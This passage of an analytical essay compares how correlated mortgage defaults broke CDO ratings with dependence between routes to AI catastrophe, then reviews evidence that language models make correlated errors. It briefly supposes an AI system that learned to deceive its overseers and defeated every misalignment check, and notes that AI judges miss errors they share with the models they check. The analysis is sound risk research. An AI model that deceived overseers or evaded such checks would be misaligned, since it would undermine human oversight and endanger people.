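| Loan default probability 10% instead of 5% | 6.3% | 17% | 10% |
| t copula between loans | 2.1% | 5.3% | 0.65% |
| t copula between loans and between tranches | 2.1% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
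| Tranche correlation 0.8 instead of 0.3 | 0.37% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

Doubling the default probability has the largest effect. It makes heavy losses on the mortgage pool 17 times as likely and a loss on the super-senior tranche about 260 times as likely, because the second stage magnifies the error in the first. Raising the tranche correlation to 0.8 makes a super-senior loss about 36 times as likely. Changing the copula both between the loans and between the tranches has nearly as large an effect as correcting the tranche correlation.

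*Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) reports that Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) found CDO ratings highly unreliable, because small errors in assumptions about the economy or losses had such large effects and because the models underestimated the correlation between securities. Repackaging tranches into further CDOs, known as CDO-squareds when the original securities are themselves CDOs, compounds the problem in the same way as in the table.

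Researchers had already written about other copulas for credit risk. Donnelly and Embrechts cite a 2001 paper by Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler, published the year Standard & Poor's released its Gaussian system. So the agencies could have tried a t copula on their loan portfolios, although they had almost no mortgage defaults from which to estimate its degrees of freedom.

The default probabilities that the agencies used were certainly far too low for what followed. MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities in CDO Evaluator, as of June 2006, with the defaults up to July 2009 on subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

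| Original rating | Assumed default probability | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.2% |
| A | 0.088% | 29% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 67% |

These securities all went through the same fall in house prices, so the column on the right is closer to a single observation than to thousands. It therefore doesn't establish that the true default probability of a BBB tranche was about 56%. If tranches fail together, a correct probability of 0.5% would produce hardly any defaults in most periods and a great many in a rare one.

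The large-pool formula shows roughly how much each error can explain. With the assumed default probability of 0.488% and a correlation of 0.3, the chance that at least 56% of BBB tranches default is less than one in two million. Increasing the default probability alone to 5% raises that chance to about one in 1,700. Increasing the correlation alone to 0.8 raises it slightly more, to about one in 660. With both changes, it is about one in 36. The disaster is therefore hard to explain without errors in both the default probabilities and the correlation.

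The two errors also had a common cause. Subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s, and MacKenzie and Spears note that the records covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one relatively mild recession. Without a severe downturn in the data, both estimates came out too low. Lending standards then fell, so even estimates that were accurate for older loans would have been too optimistic for loans made in 2006. By the end of 2009, 16% of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure and another 25% were behind on payments.

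### Incentives and the gaming of ratings

Banks and investors also had reasons to prefer the optimistic numbers. Issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities and could choose the agency with the most favourable view, a practice known as rating shopping. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many fund managers could not buy securities below a minimum rating.

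Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence of rating shopping. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had shown the security to several agencies and published only the highest rating. Tranches rated only by Standard & Poor's did worse than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so issuers had less opportunity to select ratings this way.

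Issuers could download Standard & Poor's software and test a CDO before submitting it, so they could exploit a rating without shopping between agencies. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still get a large enough AAA tranche. High yields usually mean that investors see high risk, so these programs tended to select securities that were riskier than their ratings implied. Because the firms assembling the pools were in effect searching for errors in the ratings, those errors did not average out over a pool.

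Faltin-Traeger and Mayer compared the securities in 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 with others from a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. Among securities with the same initial rating, those in CDOs were downgraded at least twice as severely. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer still found a gap of 50% to 100% after accounting for initial yield and other characteristics that a buyer could have observed. The securities that performed worst were those that some CDOs bought and synthetic CDOs also referenced without owning.

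The sample contains only CDOs that the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA covered, so it may not represent the whole market. Still, the result makes it hard to blame the rating formula alone. If the formula had been the only problem, the mortgage securities inside CDOs should have done about as badly as similar securities outside them.

The comparison also makes rating shopping a less simple explanation. Securities that appeared in both kinds of CDO had ratings from 2.5 of the three agencies on average, compared with 2.1 for the typical security outside CDOs, so having more ratings did not keep the worst securities out of CDOs. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that many CDOs received a larger share of AAA ratings than the agencies' published guidelines justified. In those cases, the agencies' discretion added to whatever errors the models contained.

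ABS CDOs may have lowered the quality of mortgages too. Investors in mezzanine mortgage tranches had traditionally studied the loans for a week or so. By 2005 or 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB tranches of subprime securities, and the time for analysis had often shrunk to less than a day. A CDO manager who disliked the available securities still had to buy something to complete the deal and earn the fee. MacKenzie thinks it plausible that this helped loosen lending standards, but calls it a hypothesis because falling house prices and rising unemployment also caused defaults, and CDOs were not the only source of demand for mortgages.

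Incentives explain only part of what went wrong. MacKenzie cites a study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, which found that the share of a mortgage security rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after adjusting for loan quality. That is consistent with a decline in rating standards. But a fall of that size would reduce the share in a typical security only from about 24% to 19%, a small change compared with default rates that were dozens or hundreds of times what the agencies had assumed.

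CDO-squareds made of corporate CDOs are a better comparison. The agencies earned fees from these too, but a single group was responsible for both stages. It pooled all the underlying corporate debts and analysed them directly, so it counted diversification only once. These CDO-squareds were less profitable to produce, and their market remained far smaller than the market for ABS CDOs. If fees alone had determined the method, the agencies would be expected to have made the same convenient mistake in both cases.

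The people who arranged the deals didn't always understand what they were selling either. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup probably wouldn't have kept tens of billions of dollars of super-senior tranches if they had known how risky those were.

### The case for and against the mathematics

Donnelly and Embrechts, writing partly in reply to Salmon, argue that mathematics did not cause the crisis and that, at worst, its misuse "partly contributed". They also criticize the Gaussian copula as too simple for the job, giving too little weight to clustered defaults, and unable to capture a market that changes quickly. They say copula methods fail in such markets exactly when people need them.

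The history of ABS CDOs mostly supports a defence of mathematics, which is compatible with criticising one model. The specialists who got a correlation of 0.8 used Vasicek's formula, the oldest and simplest Gaussian copula model. The main error was that the rating agencies entered the wrong correlation and treated a tranche as if it were a bond. Someone using the same mathematics could have found both problems, and a few people did.

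The defence is less convincing if it implies that only the model's users were at fault. The model required a correlation that nobody could estimate from the available data, and it turned whatever number an analyst supplied into a precise-looking probability. It also allowed the CDO group to rate a CDO without looking at any of the underlying mortgages. A cruder approach might have done better. MacKenzie argues that if the ABS group had applied its own AAA stress scenario to all the mortgages behind a mezzanine ABS CDO, most of the BBB tranches would probably have stopped paying in that scenario, and the CDO could not have had a large AAA tranche.

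Donnelly and Embrechts also claim that many companies would have avoided AAA senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula. The two-stage example partly supports this, since a t copula at both stages raises the probability of a super-senior loss from 0.04% to 1.2%. But many buyers tested nothing. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare.

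Hardie and MacKenzie argue that proper testing would often have cost more than the investment earned. The Dublin unit that ruined the German bank Landesbank Sachsen made only €44 million in profit in 2005 on €8.3 billion of investments. An investor with that margin could not afford to analyze every CDO in detail, since each had its own legal documents and a pool of securities that contained thousands of loans. A better copula would have made little difference to investors who relied entirely on the rating, unless the rating agencies had adopted it.

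Tail dependence in the strict sense can therefore explain only a small part of the failure. The tranches would have failed together even under a Gaussian copula, whose tail dependence coefficient is zero, because they all depended on the same national conditions. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 or more between tranches would have ended most of the business in mezzanine ABS CDOs without any change of copula. A t copula would not have corrected default probabilities estimated from good years or stopped issuers from picking the worst securities that a given rating allowed.

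The share is hard to estimate, but it is not zero, because a t copula would have made the senior tranches look considerably riskier even with the agencies' other inputs. Nobody knows what copula mortgage defaults followed, since the United States had only one national collapse in house prices after the Great Depression, and a Gaussian copula with a higher correlation can match almost any single loss. There is much stronger evidence that the agencies underestimated dependence in bad conditions than that they needed a copula with a positive tail dependence coefficient to describe it.

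## How dependence between AI risks changes the chance of catastrophe

Positive dependence between AI risks can raise or lower the chance of a final catastrophe, depending on how many things have to go wrong. If any one route is enough, society is like an investor holding a thin equity tranche, which the first default wipes out. For given marginal probabilities, dependence then lowers the risk, because the failures are concentrated in fewer possible futures. If a final catastrophe requires several routes together, or the failure of several safeguards, society is like a senior investor, and dependence raises the risk.

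### Three routes and a crisis

Suppose that misalignment, misuse and AI-driven conflict each have a 5% marginal probability of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period. There is also a 5% chance that the period contains a crisis, such as a sudden jump in AI capability during a confrontation between major powers. In a crisis, each route has a 60% chance of leading to catastrophe. Without one, each has a chance of about 2.1%, which is the figure that brings the marginal probability to 5%:

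0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2.1% = 5%.

Within each state, crisis or no crisis, the routes are independent. All these inputs are purely illustrative.

The probability that all three routes lead to catastrophe is

0.05 × 0.6³ + 0.95 × 0.021³ = 1.08%,

and nearly all of it comes from the crisis. The probability that none does is 0.05 × 0.4³ + 0.95 × 0.9789³, or 89.4%, which leaves 10.6% for at least one.

| Routes that lead to catastrophe | With the crisis state | If independent |
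|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.6% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 1.08% | 0.0125% |

Compared with independence, the possibility of a crisis makes a triple catastrophe about 86 times as likely and reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe by about a quarter. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.15 in both columns.

These results are sensitive to the 60% chance assigned to each route in a crisis. If that chance were only 30%, with each route's overall probability still at 5%, the probability of all three would drop to 0.14% and the probability of at least one would rise to 13.4%.

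Data from a calm period would show no link between the routes. An analyst with only such data would treat the routes as independent and take 2.1% as the marginal probability of each. The analyst would then estimate a 6.2% chance of at least one catastrophe and about a one in 100,000 chance of all three, and both estimates would be too low.

A forecaster who learns that a crisis is possible should therefore check whether the marginal probabilities already account for one. If the 5% figures do, the estimated chance of at least one catastrophe should fall from 14.3% to 10.6%. If the forecaster used 2.1% figures that assume calm conditions, the estimate should rise from 6.2% to 10.6%.

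Dependence also reduces the benefit of eliminating a single route to catastrophe. Under independence, eliminating one of the three routes lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. With the crisis state, the reduction is only 2.4 points, because in a crisis there is still an 84% chance that at least one of the other two routes leads to catastrophe. Preventing the crisis would lower the chance by 4.4 points and almost eliminate the risk of a triple catastrophe.

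### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The choice between the "at least one" row and the lower rows corresponds closely to a distinction in the literature on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or its prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that researchers have neglected the accumulative hypothesis, but does not deny the decisive one.

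The main illustration, set in 2040, combines harms that don't look existential by themselves. After years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations, a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Disinformation has left people distrustful and divided, so unrest spreads and order is hard to restore. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

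If several routes are decisive, any one is enough to cause catastrophe, so the "at least one" row applies. The lower rows fit the accumulative story, but they overstate the coincidence it needs, because damage can last. Suppose three kinds of disruption strike independently, each on average 20 years after society has recovered from the last one of its kind. If recovery takes one year, society is recovering from all three at once about 0.011% of the time. If it takes five years, the figure is 0.8%, 74 times as much. Slow recovery can therefore produce compound crises even when the disruptions begin independently.

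Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. The example given is COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could be global. It is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of the systems that COVID-19 disrupted recovered within a few years.

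A more specific mechanism comes from Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of harms that interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. For Bales, the main reason is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others:

- Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Responding to cyberattacks or biological weapons may use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
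- Wealth may insulate elites from the harm and leave them with little reason to act.
- Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are.

The second of these is a shared defence, like the rescue service that can handle only two emergencies a week. The harms can also form loops. For example, disinformation could damage the economy, and the resulting unemployment could make more people receptive to disinformation.

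Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the near term, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions exclude the usual decisive takeover, so the argument doesn't show that such a takeover is less likely than a polycrisis. Bales also acknowledges that interactions can reduce harm, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

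### When one catastrophe might be survivable

Most people would probably put some weight on both structures. A single catastrophe might be final, and two at once would be harder to survive. The result then depends on how fast the chance of a permanent loss grows with the number of catastrophes. The next table applies four assumptions about this growth to the three-route example.

| Chance that the loss is permanent after one, two or three catastrophes | Total risk with the crisis state | Total risk if independent |
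|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 10.6% | 14.3% |
| 10%, 19%, 27% | 1.45% | 1.49% |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 0%, 100%, 100% | 3.4% | 0.7% |

In the second row, each catastrophe separately has a 10% chance of being final, and a second one does not hinder recovery from the first. Dependence still lowers the total risk slightly. So society is in the senior investor's position only if it could recover from one catastrophe and the catastrophes make one another harder to survive.

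Dependence between AI risks doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes, but it can change the chance of a permanent loss. It raises that risk if the chance of a permanent loss grows faster than in proportion to the number of catastrophes, lowers it if the chance grows more slowly, and has no effect if the two are proportional. This is the same condition as in Bales's definition, with harm measured as the chance of a permanent loss. A forecaster who accepts the polycrisis argument should therefore worry about dependence, while one who rejects it should regard dependence as neutral or mildly reassuring.

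Dependence can raise the total risk without extreme interaction between catastrophes. In this example, if two or more catastrophes are always final, dependence raises the total risk as long as a single catastrophe is final less than about 42% of the time.

Sienicki and Sienicki allow for both structures. In their account, AI could cause harm on a civilisational scale through a single action with direct consequences, a weakness that several systems share, or contagion. They also point out that interactions sometimes help institutions absorb a disruption.

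They do give a formula that separates the two effects of dependence. For existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe,

probability = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe).

In the third row of the table, dependence lowers the first factor from 14.3% to 10.6%, because the catastrophes overlap. It raises the second from 12% to 27%, because a larger share of the remaining cases involve two or three catastrophes. The increase in the second factor outweighs the fall in the first. Sienicki and Sienicki count a gradual and permanent loss of human control separately, because it might happen without any identifiable catastrophe.

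### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If someone does build such systems, alignment means their goals keep them from destroying humanity, and oversight means people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers of protection fail. Humanity is therefore in the same position as the senior investor, and dependence between the layers makes destruction more likely.

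Cappelen and colleagues recognise that survival depends partly on whether the layers fail independently of one another. They multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through the fourth, so their calculation doesn't assume independence. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If that chance is 10% for each layer, the probability is about 66%, and if it is 90%, the probability is 0.01%.

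This product is correct under any pattern of dependence, as long as the inputs really are conditional probabilities. The dependence is therefore implicit in the inputs, and the method doesn't help a forecaster estimate it correctly.

Suppose, for example, that powerful AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. In the hard case each layer fails with probability 80%, and in the easy case with probability 20%, independently within each case. Each layer has a 50% chance of working overall, so a forecaster who assessed them one at a time might also put the chance that all four fail at 6.25%. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or about 21%. To reach it, the forecaster would have to use each layer's chance of working given that the earlier layers failed. That chance falls from 50% for the first layer to 32% for the second, 24% for the third and 21% for the fourth, because each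 failure makes the hard case more likely.

A common cause of failure makes the most optimistic calculation by Cappelen and colleagues look especially doubtful. To get a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a forecaster has to remain 90% confident in oversight even after both plateaus and alignment have failed. Cappelen and colleagues also reject that level of optimism, but on the grounds that each story faces serious difficulties of its own.

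The failure of one safety layer may also make another less likely to fail. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the shock might have led to a ban. An early failure of oversight would then make a cultural plateau more likely, and multiplying the separate failure probabilities of those two layers would overstate the danger. Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that preventing accidents may have this hidden downside, not that people should let them happen.

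The survival stories also suggest one reason the routes to catastrophe should be positively dependent. Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau strictly enough to rule out destruction by terrorists who misuse AI or by a rogue system, so both routes require somebody to build extremely powerful AI. Suppose the chance of that is 25%, as it would be if each plateau had a 50% chance, and that misuse and misalignment each have a marginal probability of 5%. Each route then has a 20% chance if somebody builds such AI. Even if the routes are independent once such AI exists, the probability of both is 25% × 20% × 20%, or 1%, four times the 0.25% it would be if they were independent overall. The probability of at least one is 9%, compared with 9.75% under overall independence.

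This source of dependence weakens as powerful AI becomes more likely. If there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it, and each route's overall probability stays the same, the probability that both happen is only twice what it would be if they were independent. Once powerful AI exists, the routes remain dependent only if they share something else, such as a crisis.

### Safeguards and the failures that remain

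Diversified mortgage tranches failed together because pooling had removed most of the risk specific to individual borrowers and left the risk from national conditions. Safeguards can have a similar effect on AI risks. If they stop every ordinary failure, the remaining failures happen only under extreme conditions, and several routes to catastrophe may share those conditions.

Suppose a route leads to catastrophe only if all its safeguards fail. The probability of a crisis is again 5%. Each safeguard fails with probability 90% in a crisis and 30% in ordinary conditions, and all failures are independent within each state. A second route has the same number of safeguards and faces the same crisis.

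| Safeguards on each route | A given route fails | Share of those failures that occur in a crisis | Both routes fail | Both, if the routes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 59% | 2.7% | 0.39% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 97% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The two routes are nearly independent with one safeguard each, but with six each, both fail about 19 times as often as independence implies. Every probability of failure in the table falls as safeguards are added, and the extra safeguards don't cause the crisis, but the failures that remain come almost entirely from it.

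The same dependence makes safeguards look more effective than they are. An engineer who tested them only in ordinary conditions would expect six safeguards to make a route to catastrophe about 37 times less likely than three would, but the actual reduction is a factor of 2.3.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an intervention may mainly prevent catastrophes that society could have recovered from. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe that still occurs then falls, even though the intervention has lowered the overall risk. A government that judged the intervention by that chance alone would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

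The best safeguards can depend on how many routes must fail to cause a final catastrophe. The next table compares two improvements in the three-route example. One stops every failure outside a crisis but does nothing during one. The other halves each route's chance of failure whether or not there is a crisis.

| Improvement | Each route | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
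| None | 5% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 1.08% |
| Stop all ordinary failures | 3% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 1.08% |
| Halve failures in both states | 2.5% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.14% |

If any one route is enough for a final catastrophe, stopping ordinary failures reduces the risk more than halving failures in both states, even though it lowers the marginal probabilities less. If a final catastrophe requires two or three routes, stopping ordinary failures barely reduces the risk, while halving failures in both states cuts it by a factor of three for two routes and eight for all three.

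The comparison with mortgages holds best when two things are true. First, a catastrophe requires many separate safeguards to fail, so an isolated lapse does little harm. Second, the circumstances that defeat the safeguards against one route to catastrophe also strain the safeguards against the others. This could happen because protections that look separate may rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

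If both conditions hold, weakly correlated safeguards can produce strongly correlated routes, just as weakly correlated loans produced strongly correlated tranches. The ratio derived for mortgage tranches also applies if each route has many safeguards and fails once a large enough share of them fail. If safeguards had a correlation of 0.10 within a route and 0.05 across routes, the conditions that decide whether each route fails would have a correlation of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5.

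The comparison fails when the extreme conditions affect only one route to catastrophe. An AI system that had learned to deceive its overseers might defeat every check on misalignment at once without affecting the checks that laboratories make before selling dangerous biological materials. The safeguards against misalignment would then be strongly dependent on one another, but the two routes could still be independent.

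It also fails when one gap is enough. A person bent on misuse may need to find only a single unprotected system, and adding safeguards to the other systems doesn't change that. Such people learn from their attempts as well. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of phishing, in which attackers use what they learned from 100 failures to design the next attempt. Catastrophes from misuse could then happen in perfectly calm conditions, however many safeguards exist on paper. (The issuers who searched for errors in mortgage ratings exploited the same kind of weakness.)

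The number of safeguards also matters. A mortgage pool contained thousands of loans, but an AI system may have only a handful of serious safeguards. With three safeguards on each route, 41% of the failures in the example above still occur in ordinary conditions. Some safeguards are meant for emergencies, such as a way to shut systems down without the public internet. If they work, they prevent the crisis failures first, which makes the remaining failures less dependent.

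### What the work on copulas has calculated

Two papers from 2025 recommend copulas for estimating AI risk, but only one uses them in a calculation, and its subject is logistics. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, models a business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Each stage has one distribution of outcomes without AI and another with it. The AI version usually performs better but has a small chance of an extremely bad outcome, set at about 2% for forecasting and for picking. A Gaussian copula joins the three stages, and a simulation adds up the total cost or delay:

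| Use of AI | Average total | Chance that the total exceeds 30 | Average of the worst 5% of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.97 | 17% | 50.45 |
| Picking only | 10.86 | 11% | 44.82 |
| All three stages | 11.83 | 5% | 63.09 |

With AI at every stage, moderately bad totals become rarer and the very worst become worse. However, Perrier built rare extreme outcomes into the AI stages, so this result could come entirely from the marginal distributions. The simulation doesn't separate their effect from that of dependence. It also couldn't show what tail dependence would add, because it uses a Gaussian copula, which has none. Perrier mentions the t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas as options but gives no results for them.

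A second simulation of the same business uses a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. Using AI at every stage raises the average total from 39.57 to 43.94 in this simulation but lowers it in the copula version. The two sets of totals are on different scales, but the difference in direction suggests that the effect of using AI depends heavily on the assumptions. Perrier describes the scenario and its outcomes as hypothetical.

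The paper's more original proposal is to borrow distributions from similar technologies when data on AI are missing. For instance, records from older warehouse machinery could supply a starting estimate for AI-driven robots, with extra weight on extreme failures. This could help estimate marginal probabilities, but the example only assumes a correlation between stages, and that dependence matters most for joint catastrophes.

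Touzet, Perrier and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation SaferAI, want developers to map each causal path from a hazard to a harm and then estimate its probability, explicitly accounting for dependence. The techniques they recommend for this include copulas, Bayesian networks and structured surveys of experts. They also describe a possible system in which independent experts audit the developers' estimates and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

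They do not make such an estimate. They list better methods for dependence and tail risk as future work, and they say that existing attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence. Published scenarios also tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so they provide little basis for estimating how one route to catastrophe relates to another.

Neither paper estimates the tail dependence between routes to an AI catastrophe. Neither do Kasirzadeh, Bales, or Sienicki and Sienicki, who argue about mechanisms, or Cappelen and colleagues, who give probabilities as examples. These works therefore provide no figure to replace the invented 60% in the three-route example, though an estimate may exist elsewhere.

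## Evidence on whether AI failures would occur together

Nobody can count how often AI catastrophes coincide, so the evidence on whether they would is indirect. It comes from measurements of how often different AI models make the same mistakes, and from security incidents at several developers in 2026. There is good evidence that models err together on ordinary tasks. The evidence that their failures coincide more often in extreme conditions is much weaker, and there is almost none on whether misalignment, misuse, conflict and infrastructure failure would coincide.

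### Shared models and suppliers

The most obvious common factor is reliance on the same software. *The Flattening* (Hatmi 2026), a student prize essay on AI risk in organisations, describes how one update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 78 minutes in July 2024. This was a clear case of one supplier causing a common shock, though it was not an AI failure. Kolt and colleagues describe two ways something similar could happen with AI. An attack that works on one model may also work on others with a similar architecture. And a model that misbehaves in one setting, such as by writing insecure code, tends to misbehave in seemingly unrelated ones, such as by giving malicious advice.

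Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The best-known theoretical treatment is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, its first choice would often still be available, and that candidate is a better hire on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though they would make better hires overall without it.

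This harm occurs in ordinary conditions, so it isn't an example of tail dependence. Its size is also in doubt. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither result is much evidence about AI catastrophes, but the first explains how firms could come to depend on one system without anyone wanting that outcome.

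### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using models from different companies avoids shared errors, using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If models picked wrong answers at random |
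|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

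They then had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs and simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the gap is legitimate, because competent firms should agree about who is unqualified.

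Random guessing is also too low a baseline for the multiple-choice results, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. They compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 38, on ten benchmarks and estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the choices of the models outside the pair. They also measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together, since texts that share more patterns compress better. On a scale where zero means no excess over chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Diversity seems to help, but even very different models failed together more often than expected by chance.

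High accuracy can also make models look more alike than they are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and still found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. If developers use one AI system to check another, the checker may therefore miss errors it would have made itself.

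*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested the common sense of 12 models, is a possible counterexample. The five pairs whose failures overlapped most were all between weaker models, and the five whose failures overlapped least all included Claude Opus 4.7. But the comparison appears to use the raw rate at which both models fail, which is bound to be low for any pair that includes a model that seldom fails.

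Some of the apparent structure in model errors comes from the tests themselves. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on a single model.

Models' failures also coincide when they write code, not just when they answer multiple-choice questions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Taking the majority result of several programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs failed independently. Combining programs from different models worked better than combining programs from one model, but no combination beat the best single model.

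### Correlated errors and joint extremes

None of this is evidence of tail dependence. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. These rates can differ sharply. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

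Even a count of joint failures needs the right comparison. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the panel was worth

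9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent votes.

Kohli found 51 items on which all nine models were wrong and 290 on which all nine were right. A one-factor Gaussian copula with the same average error rate and the same average correlation predicts about 50 and 280. Ordinary correlation therefore explains nearly all of the joint failures, even though independent errors would have produced fewer than one. This is only mild evidence against tail dependence, because each model was wrong about a third of the time, and errors that common are hardly extreme.

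Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, made the same kind of comparison with a much larger group and did find an excess. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17. Chen fitted several copulas to the pairwise results and calculated how often each would have all 67 models fail:

| Source | Problems on which all 67 models fail |
|---|---|
| Observed | 5.2% |
| Gaussian copula, one common correlation | 2.1% |
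| Gaussian copula, a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, with a tail dependence coefficient of 0.69 | 2.6% |

The Gaussian copula is a natural choice for modeling language-model errors, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses it. In Chen's data, the Gaussian copula predicts fewer than half of the joint failures. The Clayton copula, which unlike the Gaussian has tail dependence, does hardly any better. Chen attributes the joint failures to a common shock, meaning that every model fails on the same few problems.

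Suppose 5% of problems are impossible for all models, and each model independently fails 10% of the rest. Two models then both fail on about 6% of problems, and 67 models all fail on about 5%. Under a Gaussian copula fitted to pairs, the probability that all models fail falls towards zero as the group grows. The copula can therefore match the joint failure rate of every pair and still badly underestimate the chance that the whole group fails. In Chen's data, the observed rate of joint failure matched the one-correlation Gaussian prediction for groups of two but was about 2.5 times the prediction for all 67 models. Kohli's panel of nine may have been too small to show such an effect.

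The Gaussian copula uses the correlation between the normal variables behind the right-or-wrong scores, which was 0.78. Using the correlation between the scores themselves, which averaged 0.53, exaggerates the gap between observed and predicted joint failures. An earlier version of Chen's analysis made this mistake and found joint failures 32 times as common as predicted.

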